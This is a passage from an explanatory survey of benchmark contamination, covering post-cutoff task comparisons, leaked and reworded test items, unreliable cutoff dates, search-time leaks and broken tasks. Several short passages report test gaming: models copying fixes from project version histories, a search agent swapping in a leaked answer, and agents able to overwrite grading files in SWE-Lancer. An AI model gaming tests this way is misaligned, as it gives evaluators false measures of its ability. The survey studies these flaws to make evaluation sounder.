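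Scores on old and new tasks are harder to compare when the tasks come from different websites. *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand long online discussions, used old threads from Stack Exchange (2008 to 2018) and new ones from Hacker News (early 2026). Models had no systematic advantage on the old threads, but the two sites have different users, subjects and posting rules, and any of these differences could have offset an advantage from memorisation.

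*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports how often one agent, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved real programming issues from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. The success rate dipped slightly in the last quarter of 2024 and then recovered, with no clear trend. The purpose was to test whether newer issues are harder, so the results are grouped by calendar date rather than by the model's cutoff. They suggest that a steady supply of issues can stay at roughly the same difficulty for a year, which a fair comparison needs.

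Medicine is an exception to the mixed pattern, though the effect is small. *LiveMedBench* (2026) collects recent clinical cases, and 32 of its 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoff than on the full collection. The largest fall was 3.99%. The full collection includes the newer cases, so this comparison understates the difference between older and newer cases. *LiveMedBench* attributes the drops to contamination and to outdated medical knowledge. The scores can't separate the two, because a model with outdated knowledge might do worse on the newer cases even without contamination.

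### Questions that nobody can answer yet

A stricter way to keep answers out of the training data is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. In a forecasting test, the model gives the probability of a future event and the researcher waits for the result. Reusing old forecasting questions brings back the risk of temporal contamination, since the model's training data may include the outcome.

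*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models' accuracy before and after their cutoffs, using 208 questions whose outcomes were already known. All models with enough questions on both sides of their cutoff were more accurate on the earlier ones. The difference ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini to 26 for Claude Sonnet. Two of Google's Gemini models also gave significantly more extreme probabilities for events before their cutoff, as expected if they had memorized some of the results.

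Removing the affected questions left 94 and changed the ranking of the models. Claude Opus fell from second to ninth place, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from fourteenth to sixth. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.53. Some of this change may be noise from using fewer questions. Still, it is a counterexample to the finding that contamination rarely reorders leaderboards. Contamination can affect the ranking here because a model with a later cutoff can have more of the outcomes in its training data than one with an earlier cutoff.

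Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set of mathematics problems contained 68 unsolved problems as of September 2026, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a fixed-budget run. A model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found, although it might recall one from an obscure paper that the organisers missed. Even two successes are therefore strong evidence of ability. But the set has no comparable group of older problems, so it can't show whether scores on older mathematics benchmarks are inflated.

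Olympiad problems fall between the two cases. The problem setters know the answers, but the problems are new to everyone else on the day of the contest. Several AI companies have claimed perfect scores at the 2026 mathematics olympiad. Direct memorisation is unlikely because the problems were new, but the companies reported the scores themselves.

### How quickly new tasks become old

Whether a task is new depends on the model's cutoff. From the circuit designs in SGAnalog, Li and Ding got 38 new tasks for GPT-5, 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Claude Opus 5, whose cutoff is May 2026. They can't calculate score decay for Opus 5 until people submit more designs for manufacturing.

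As another check, Li and Ding removed the designers' labels from the diagrams they gave Opus 5. The model's rate of exact matches fell from 51.5% to 36.4%. The labels may have helped it recognise familiar circuits, but they may also help a reader follow the wires. Li and Ding lean towards the second explanation because the model's partial-credit score did not change.

LiveCodeBench lost tasks in the same way. To compare all models fairly, Jain and colleagues had to discard all problems from before September 2023, when DeepSeek released its models. That reduced the benchmark from 511 problems to 349.

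A task written after one model's cutoff may soon predate another's. *BioStudyBench* lists cutoffs of September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, January 2026 for GLM 5.3, 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. It uses only papers from after June 2026, so that every task is new to every model. This prevents earlier exposure to the tasks from affecting the ranking, but it leaves no older tasks for calculating a drop in scores.

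Other projects keep tasks from both before and after the cutoff and add to the newer group. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of how households spend and save, compares matched samples from the two groups. When Claude Fable 5.1 came out with a cutoff of June 2026, *HouseholdBench* added a separate comparison using 454 items released from 1 July onwards.

Publishing a benchmark also shortens its useful life, because its tasks and solutions can then be used to train the next model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark test sets have now entered the pretraining data of base models, whereas earlier evidence mainly concerned post-training. Keeping a dataset private until its release may not prevent leaks. Li and Flanigan found that later versions of GPT-3 did unusually well on FOMC, a dataset about US central bank statements that was officially released after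 their training data ended. Before publishing the dataset, its creators had experimented with GPT-3, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used the data from those experiments to update its models.

Live benchmarks keep replacing their tasks, which makes progress harder to measure. If last year's model scored 40% on last year's problems and this year's model scores 50% on this year's, the difference could come from the models or from the problems. To rule out a difference in the problems, researchers have to run both models on the same tasks, all dated after the later model's cutoff. The older model must still be available, and researchers must wait until enough new tasks exist, by which time the developer may have released another model.

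## Can leaked material leave no drop after the cutoff?

A model can do just as well on questions whose sources appeared after its cutoff as on questions whose sources it saw in training. The most direct study of this is *Test of Time*, which Zhang and colleagues presented in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They found that with the same source papers, performance can drop after the cutoff or hold steady, depending on how the questions are made.

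### One set of papers, two kinds of question

Zhang and colleagues collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv, a public archive, between May 2023 and June 2025. Training data commonly includes arXiv papers, so a model has probably seen many of the older ones. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to write questions from theorems in the papers. Each question has one definite answer and requires at least five steps of reasoning. After automatic filtering and a human check, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained.

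Eight models, two from each of four developers, answered these questions without web access. Their stated cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to January 2025. Scores were higher on papers from after the cutoff in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, though they should have been lower if having seen a paper helped. The mean change was +2.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78. The two exceptions were in mathematics, where Llama-3.3-70B fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5.

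That interval treats the 16 results as independent, but all eight models answered the same questions. If the newer questions happened to be easier, most of the results would rise together, so the uncertainty is larger than the interval shows. Contamination can't explain a rise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers on arXiv may include more trivial ones, but they call the rise an open puzzle.

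They then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five meaningful terms from each paper's abstract. In one abstract, the model has to work out that the paper is about "stochastic" processes. For the same paper, o4-mini wrote a question about a sequence of numbers that never changes direction and stays within fixed limits. The question asks how far along it one must look to be sure of finding a stretch where the numbers barely change.

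The table gives the share of blanks each model filled correctly, as judged by a separate copy of o4-mini. RealMath, an earlier benchmark that also generates questions from mathematics papers, had also shown no decay.

| Papers | Model | Before cutoff (%) | After cutoff (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMath | GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.0 | −3.8 |
| RealMath | Llama-3.1-405B | 48.1 | 42.9 | −5.3 |
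| RealMath | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.1 | 41.5 | −3.5 |
| *Test of Time* | o4-mini | 49.7 | 49.0 | −0.7 |
| *Test of Time* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.0 | 37.7 | −2.3 |
| *Test of Time* | Llama-4-Scout | 34.2 | 32.7 | −1.5 |

The decay is much weaker on the second set of papers, which has 400 papers with five blanks each. If the blanks are independent and split evenly at the cutoff, each change has a standard error of about 2 points. All three models' scores on the blanks fell, but none of the falls is clearly distinguishable from chance, and Llama-4-Scout's score rose slightly on one measure of word overlap. The same models' scores on the written questions rose by between 1.5 and 5.1 points, so scores on the two kinds of question do seem to change differently.

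The blanks and the written questions also differ in content, since each blank is filled with a word from the abstract, while a written question is about a result in the body of the paper. A model could remember the abstract perfectly and still be unable to answer the written question.

### Rewriting problems that had shown decay

Several models had scored lower on newer programming problems in LiveCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the benchmark's problems, changing the names, settings and test values but little else, so that the same algorithm would still solve each one. For example, a task about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given combined total.

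GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed visible decay on the original problems and no clear decay on the rewritten ones. Zhang and colleagues show this in a graph of monthly scores but don't state the size of the change or which scores moved. If the scores on older problems fell to the level of the newer ones, the original wording had probably helped the models recall solutions. If the scores on newer problems rose, o4-mini's rewriting may only have made those problems clearer. The DeepSeek model from the original tests would have been a better model to test, because DeepSeek's models had shown the sharpest drop, but it was no longer available.

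Results on questions about news events were mixed. Zhang and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from dated events on Wikipedia, then had o4-mini reword each question while leaving the answer options unchanged.

| Change after cutoff (points) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | −7.59 | −2.65 | −1.04 |
| Reworded questions | −4.99 | −0.62 | +2.81 |

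Rewording weakened the decay for all three models, but about two thirds of it remained for GPT-4o-mini. We should expect some decay here even if no question leaked, since a model can't know about events after its cutoff. Rewording can't supply that knowledge, so GPT-4's rise suggests some of the newer questions became easier to guess.

### Tracing an answer back to its source

A score can't show whether a model is drawing on a particular paper. For that, Zhang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how the model's answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more in training. The estimate for a document z is

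influence(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and f is the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇f makes that answer more likely. L is the model's error in predicting document z, so training on z moves the weights in the direction −∇L. The middle term corrects for the model being more sensitive to some weight changes than to others, and the constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The influence is high when the two directions agree, meaning that more training on the document would have made the answer more likely.

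The experiment required a model whose training data is public, so Zhang and colleagues used OLMo2-7B-Instruct. They picked 40 arXiv papers from its training data, made one fill-in-the-blank question and one written question from each paper, and ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents by influence on each question. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For written questions, it ranked first 17.5% of the time and in the top three 25% of the time.

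Part of this difference may come from shared wording, because a fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract. The sample is also a tiny part of the training data, so other documents may have mattered more.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they say this analysis reveals a lack of decay on questions from contaminated papers. They report how the documents ranked but not whether the model answered correctly. All 40 papers were also in the training data, so there is no newer group to compare them with.

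### Hidden or harmless?

There are two ways to explain why the written questions show no decay. The leak may have inflated scores on the older questions while easier newer questions hid the effect. Or the models may have seen the papers without gaining any points from them, which would be exposure without score inflation. In both cases,

change after the cutoff = gain from easier questions − inflation of the older scores

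A rise of 2 points could mean that the newer questions were 2 points easier and nothing was inflated, or that they were 5 points easier and the older scores were inflated by 3.

The explanations make different predictions about two models from the same developer. O3-mini has a stated cutoff of October 2023 and o4-mini of June 2024, so papers from the months in between are new only to o3-mini. If seeing those papers inflated o4-mini's score, its lead over o3-mini should be larger on them than on papers new to both models. Otherwise, the lead should be about the same. Both models answer the same questions, so a change in difficulty would mostly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues have the scores for this comparison but report each model's averages separately. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model and include the papers in only one copy's training data.

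The influence results suggest that the exposure was harmless. If a model were recalling its answers from the source papers, those papers would probably rank near the top more often. They still ranked first for 7 of 40 written questions, far more often than chance would produce among 10,000 documents, so some inflation remains possible.

Which explanation is right matters a lot to someone who wants a fair score, because questions that exposure doesn't help with are good questions. It matters less to someone asking whether the papers leaked, because the lack of decay would be misleading under either explanation. Zhang and colleagues stress that they do not take a lack of decay as proof of no contamination.

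Methods that look inside the model can miss a leak too. *Excess Separability* (2026) examined a small model deliberately trained 50 times on test questions about everyday physical reasoning. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could not distinguish those questions from comparable unseen ones, although the model had demonstrably memorised them. The result covers only one model and one benchmark, but it shows that a negative finding does not necessarily rule out a leak.

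### Training on the test can raise scores on new questions

A leak can also raise scores a lot without causing decay, if it raises them on old and new questions alike. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3, an open model, on exact copies of one half with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on both halves.

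| Benchmark | Before training (%) | Half used in training (%) | Unseen half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |

Suppose the half used in training dated from before a model's cutoff and the unseen half from after it. On MuSR, scores would drop by 0.6 points after the cutoff, even though training on the first half had added more than 21 points to both halves. On MBPP, the drop would be 14.2 points and the leak would be obvious. ZebraLogic is less informative, because about half of it had leaked into Olmo 3's training data before the experiment.

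Whether the rise on the unseen half of MuSR counts as inflation depends on what Olmo 3 learned. It may have become better at reasoning about stories, partly by imitating Claude's solutions. But its score on TrueDetective, a related set of detective puzzles, did not improve. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning a gain that carries over to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They acknowledge that the TrueDetective evidence is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it both before and after training.

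The effect doesn't depend on exact copies of test questions. In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were reworded questions from half of MuSR and the rest were ordinary. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unseen half than copies of the same models trained only on ordinary examples. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the copy trained only on ordinary examples got worse.

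Reworded copies of test questions also occur in real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", their term for tasks that are worded differently but teach a model enough to solve the test question. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP. Standard filters for leaked tests look mainly for shared text, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

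The 76% is uncertain, partly because a language model judged whether each pair of tasks matched. In a hand-checked sample, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that did not match. With 100 or more candidates per test problem, even a low error rate can produce a false match for many problems. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the matches to reduce such errors. They regard their figures as lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some real duplicates.

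This weakens the guarantee that a post-cutoff task seems to offer. A contest problem can be new and still have the same solution as an old problem the model was trained on. If near-copies are about as common among newer problems as among older ones, they will raise both scores, and scores won't drop after the cutoff. But near-copies don't always help. On ZebraLogic, training on reworded puzzles barely changed the scores, and one combination of changes lowered them by more than 8 points on both halves.

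Even a benchmark's style can spread into training data. *ThunderSync* (2026) points out that SWE-smith, a system that generates programming tasks for training, used a task description from SWE-bench Verified as an example of style. If a model is trained on SWE-smith's tasks, a new issue written in that style may therefore resemble its training data, even if the issue comes from a project the model wasn't trained on.

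### Cutoff dates that are wrong

So far, the stated cutoff has been assumed to separate what a model has seen from what it hasn't. If it doesn't, then

measured decay = inflation × (share of older tasks seen − share of newer tasks seen)

assuming that the two groups are equally hard and that exposure adds the same number of points to every task seen. In an invented example, exposure adds 10 points, but the model has seen only 70% of the tasks dated before its cutoff and has also seen 20% of those dated after it. The measured decay is 5 points, half of what a perfect split would show.

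A model may have seen few of the tasks from just before its cutoff because its data is older than the cutoff suggests. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how well various models predicted monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. They call the date of the best-predicted version the effective cutoff. For models trained on a collection called the Pile, this matched the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. But the RedPajama models best predicted versions from 2019, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023.

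Cheng and colleagues traced early effective cutoffs to the training data. New web crawls contain many old pages, and the programs that remove duplicates often miss near-identical versions of an article. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data predated 2023. An early effective cutoff means that older versions dominated the data, but the model may still have seen later ones.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for dates at which their accuracy suddenly fell. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates, in February 2023 and December 2024, so it knew less about the last two years before its stated cutoff than about earlier events. Asking a model for its own cutoff was not a reliable substitute for this test, since Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than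 both its developer's date and the test result.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the last sudden fall was in June 2024, but *Test of Time* used a cutoff of January 2025. About half a year of papers counted as old may therefore have been largely new to this model, which would hide some decay. This is uncertain because the model refused nearly all the later news questions, and a developer can train a model to refuse questions about events its data covers. A model that knows little recent news may also still have seen recent physics papers.

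A model can also have seen material from after its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only pretraining, while post-training uses data collected later. In one test, they told GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, that its cutoff was November 2023. It then correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents to 15 November. They accept that this could have been a guess, because in October people were already discussing a possible November meeting.

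They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or using the model's release date instead, though both options reduce the number of new tasks. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, counts those posted from 1 May 2026 as new, but three of its nine models have stated cutoffs in June 2026. Its evaluation set includes only 56 of the newer puzzles, and it presents the comparison as a useful check, not a decisive test.

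Telling a model to ignore later information, the shortcut that *BioStudyBench* rejected, can't make up for a wrong cutoff date either. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) first checked that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could correctly give the outcomes of certain events. They then asked the models to answer as if it were an earlier date. The models often used the later information anyway, and the problem persisted across five ways of giving the instruction.

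### Answers found during the test

A correct cutoff offers no protection if the model can search the web, because it can look up answers that were never in its training data. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI tested three Perplexity search agents on public benchmarks and checked whether the agents had retrieved copies of the questions from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets.

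On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, each agent found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and 2% to 4% on GPQA, a test of advanced science. In one case, an agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found.

Agents might find copies more often for questions that are easy anyway, so Han and colleagues reran the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the copies added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA, agents were no more accurate on the affected questions than on the rest, which suggests that they could already solve most of the questions they looked up.

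Hugging Face is unlikely to be the only source of leaked answers. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Some of the excluded pages may have contained the answers, but others may have been legitimate newer sources.

Search can distort a comparison of scores before and after the cutoff in either direction. If agents find answers to old and new tasks equally often, search inflates both scores and there is no drop. If the older tasks have more copies online, agents will score higher on them, and scores will drop after the cutoff even if nothing leaked into the training data.

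Limiting searches by date does not stop all leaks. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo with results restricted to January to September 2024. They found a page dated January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was not announced until October. Websites update pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using what became important later.

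A stored copy of the web from before the test's release is safer, because nobody can add to it afterwards. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, requires such a copy for any evaluation that uses search. It also puts an identifying string in every task file so that developers can filter the files out of future training data, but this works only if they choose to.

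## What else makes post-cutoff tasks harder?

Models can also score lower on post-cutoff tasks when no earlier tasks have leaked into their training data. The newer tasks may be harder, more of them may be broken, or they may need facts or software that didn't exist when the developer collected the training data. If there are only a few dozen newer tasks, the drop may be due to chance.

### Writing new problems of the same difficulty

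In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 word problems in school arithmetic. By mid-2024, the top models' reported scores were above 95%. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new test designed to match GSM8k, to find out how much of this performance came from memorization. People wrote all of its problems without help from language models. (A different team wrote *Test of Time*.)

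Each writer saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took as many. Someone else solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this and a further quality check. Because models do worse with big numbers, the team dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as GSM8k's, leaving 1,205.

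Two tests with people suggest that GSM1k and GSM8k are well matched. Given five problems, one of them from GSM1k, people picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. But with so few people, each average is uncertain by roughly 0.3 problems, so this result alone can't rule out that GSM1k is a little harder.

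The models' scores are better evidence of whether GSM1k is harder than GSM8k. Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k, and the other leading models did about equally well on both. But nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on GSM1k, and the largest drop for any model was 8 points. If the new problems were simply harder, the leading models should have lost points too, although models scoring near the top of the scale would lose fewer.

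The drop still doesn't necessarily mean the test leaked. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to produce the text of GSM8k's problems, a likelihood that should be higher if the model had trained on them. It was only loosely related to the size of the drop (rank correlation 0.36). Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra mathematical training, had one of the largest drops but a fairly low likelihood. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8k problems, had almost no drop. Developers can also tune a model to a test by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever version scores best.

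A model whose score drops may still be able to do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

### When every model does worse

Image recognition researchers had met the same problem five years earlier. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures in use for almost a decade. They took pictures from the original sources and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

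The models scored lower on the new pictures than on the old ones, but later models generally lost less accuracy than earlier ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old pictures, later models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Between AlexNet, an early neural network, and the best model tested, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 26.4 points on the old pictures and 28.2 on the new ones, so the benchmark gain generalised.

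Recht and colleagues therefore think that the new pictures were harder, and they offer a simple model of how this would affect scores:

accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)]

Here s is the model's skill, μ is the average difficulty of the pictures and σ is how much their difficulty varies. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If only μ rises, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by about the same amount for every model. The last column of this table shows that calculation for three of the CIFAR-10 results.

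| Model | Old pictures (%) | New pictures (%) | Drop (points) | Drop in Φ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| VGG, an older network | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Random features, an earlier method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The same increase in difficulty can therefore lower one model's score by 3 points and another's by 12. Someone comparing the drops in points might wrongly conclude that the weakest model had memorised the test.

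The extra difficulty seems to have come from a small detail of how the team chose the pictures. For ImageNet, paid workers look at a grid of pictures and select those that show a given object. Recht and colleagues made three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool, which differed in how often workers had selected the pictures. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set meant to match the original's selection rates, 3.2 points lower on pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on those selected most often.

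In a small experiment with CIFAR-10, people's average accuracy was about the same on the old and new pictures that were hardest for models. Two tests can therefore be equally hard for people but not for models, which is a problem for both GSM1k's checks and contest ratings. Human ratings still have some use, since Roberts and colleagues found that GPT models' success on Codeforces followed the site's difficulty ratings even for problems from after the cutoff, which the models couldn't have memorized.

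Another option is to estimate difficulty using other models. *Excess Separability* proposes rating each task by the share of a panel of models that solves it. The panel would include only models that predate the benchmark or have verified clean training data, and such models tend to be old and weak. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated how hard each question in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was for 99 early models and for 606 recent ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83, compared with the roughly 0.97 expected if they differed only by noise. An old panel can therefore predict fairly well which tasks will be hard for a new model, but it will misjudge some.

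### Tasks made difficult on purpose

Some new tasks are meant to be harder. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated new tasks for the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench using its existing tools. Their method, TASTE, samples thousands of tool-call sequences that a language model judges plausible, such as finding a booking, cancelling it and issuing a refund. It then picks a varied selection and has another model write a customer request around each one. The resulting benchmark more than doubles the variety of tool combinations an agent has to carry out.

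A last step makes the tasks harder without changing the correct sequence of calls. It makes the simulated customer vague or uncooperative, or has the customer ask for something the company's policy forbids. It also adds decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no seats left.

These are the success rates before and after, with Gemini 3 Flash simulating the customer. The old tasks come from a corrected version of the benchmark.

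| Agent | Airline | Shop | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 → 0.21 | 0.79 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.92 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.44 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.50 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.27 | 0.40 → 0.38 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.49 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.54 | 0.81 → 0.72 |

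Gemini 3 Flash's fall from 0.88 on the old tasks to 0.44 on the new ones could reflect harder tasks rather than a leak. Keren and colleagues also tested two agents on the new tasks before the last step, which made them harder. That step cut success by 36% to 55%, about as much as Gemini 3 Flash lost. Both versions were equally new to the agents, so a leak can't explain the difference between them.

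Comparing the old tasks with the new ones as they were before the last step wouldn't settle the matter either, because the new tasks were deliberately free of ambiguity at that point and so may have been easier than the old ones. Keren and colleagues conclude that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. The results show that there is a lot these agents can't handle, but since difficult customers can lower almost any agent's score, they don't show that the old scores were wrong about the old tasks.

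### Facts and software from after the cutoff

A model's training data has no information about what happened after its cutoff, which partly explains why *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* found lower accuracy on later events.

Programming tasks can have the same problem less obviously. Suppose a task from 2026 uses a library that renamed one of its functions that spring. A model with a 2025 cutoff writes the old name, and the program crashes. The model's score on 2026 tasks falls, even though no older task leaked and the model programs as well as before. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating the exact versions of tools and packages in the task. This helps only if the model knows the version or can read its documentation. Including the documentation would be a useful test. If the drop disappears, the model was missing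 knowledge. If it remains, the cause is still uncertain, because the model may have ignored the documentation, as some models seem to have ignored the articles in AntiLeakBench.

Old tasks can also go out of date, which instead makes new tasks look easier by comparison. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its section on the Chrome browser, so the benchmark underestimated one agent's success in that section by 28 points. Comparing these tasks with newly written ones could therefore have missed a real leak of the old tasks.

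### Broken tasks

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark whose tasks also come from the history of real software projects. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined these and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five software engineers checked each flagged task, and the count was 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the true number could be higher.

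OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds. Three make a capable model fail: tests that require details the task never mentions, descriptions that leave out requirements the tests enforce, and descriptions that point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth kind, tests that barely check the requested feature, lets a poor solution pass.

People disagree about which kind of fault is most common. In OpenAI's audit, weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, found weak tests to be the most common fault. It also found a task where the tests require a wrong answer. A bug in the project made the "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and the benchmark's tests date from before the developers noticed.

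The best score on these 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The faults alone can't explain most of this rise, because the tasks didn't change. But 80.3% is suspiciously high. By the engineers' labels, 65.9% of the tasks are sound and another 9.4% are too lenient. A model that passed all of these would score 75.3%, so the best model must also have passed at least 5% of the benchmark, about 37 tasks, despite tests or descriptions that should have made it fail. By the agents' labels, it must have passed at least 3.6% this way.

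Some of those tasks may have been unfair rather than impossible, so a good guess was enough. The model may also have remembered the original fix or looked it up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

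A comparison by date can mislead if older and newer tasks are broken at different rates. A model that solves 80% of sound tasks and no broken ones would score 76% on the older tasks if 5% of them were broken, but 56% on the newer tasks if 30% were. Newer tasks may well have more faults, because fewer people have had time to find them.

Faults that raise scores on older tasks can also create a drop on newer ones. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench were requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The benchmark treated an unchanged database as a correct refusal, so an agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. If a newer set of tasks had no such requests, the score for doing nothing would fall from 38% to zero, and a weak agent's score might fall too. In SWE-Lancer, a test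 of freelance programming work, agents could overwrite the files used to grade them and score 100% without solving anything.

Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for odd patterns in a trial run. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible. If they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) makes a similar check by predicting each task's difficulty before any agent tries it, then subtracting the prediction from the difficulty measured when agents do. A task that is much harder than predicted may be broken, while one that is much easier may be familiar from training. A gap in either direction could also come from a poor prediction, so the method is a way to choose which tasks to inspect by hand.

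### How many tasks does a comparison need?

Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems in an exam with 30 problems. The standard error of that score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073

or about 7 points. If another exam of the same length is equally hard, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √2 × 7.3, which is about 10 points, and a 95% interval of about ±20. The model could easily score 87% on last year's exam and 73% on this year's without any change in difficulty and without any leak.

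Larger tests give much narrower intervals. With 1,205 problems on each side, as in GSM1k, the interval at 80% accuracy is about ±3 points, which is small enough to take the 6-point and 8-point drops seriously, but not a 2-point drop.

To plan a test, one can ask how many tasks it takes to detect a drop of a given size. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the test finds a real drop of that size four times out of five. This requires the drop to be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for significance at the 5% level, plus 0.84 for the power). *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* uses the same rule. For scores near 50%, the number of tasks needed on each side is

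n = 2.8² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

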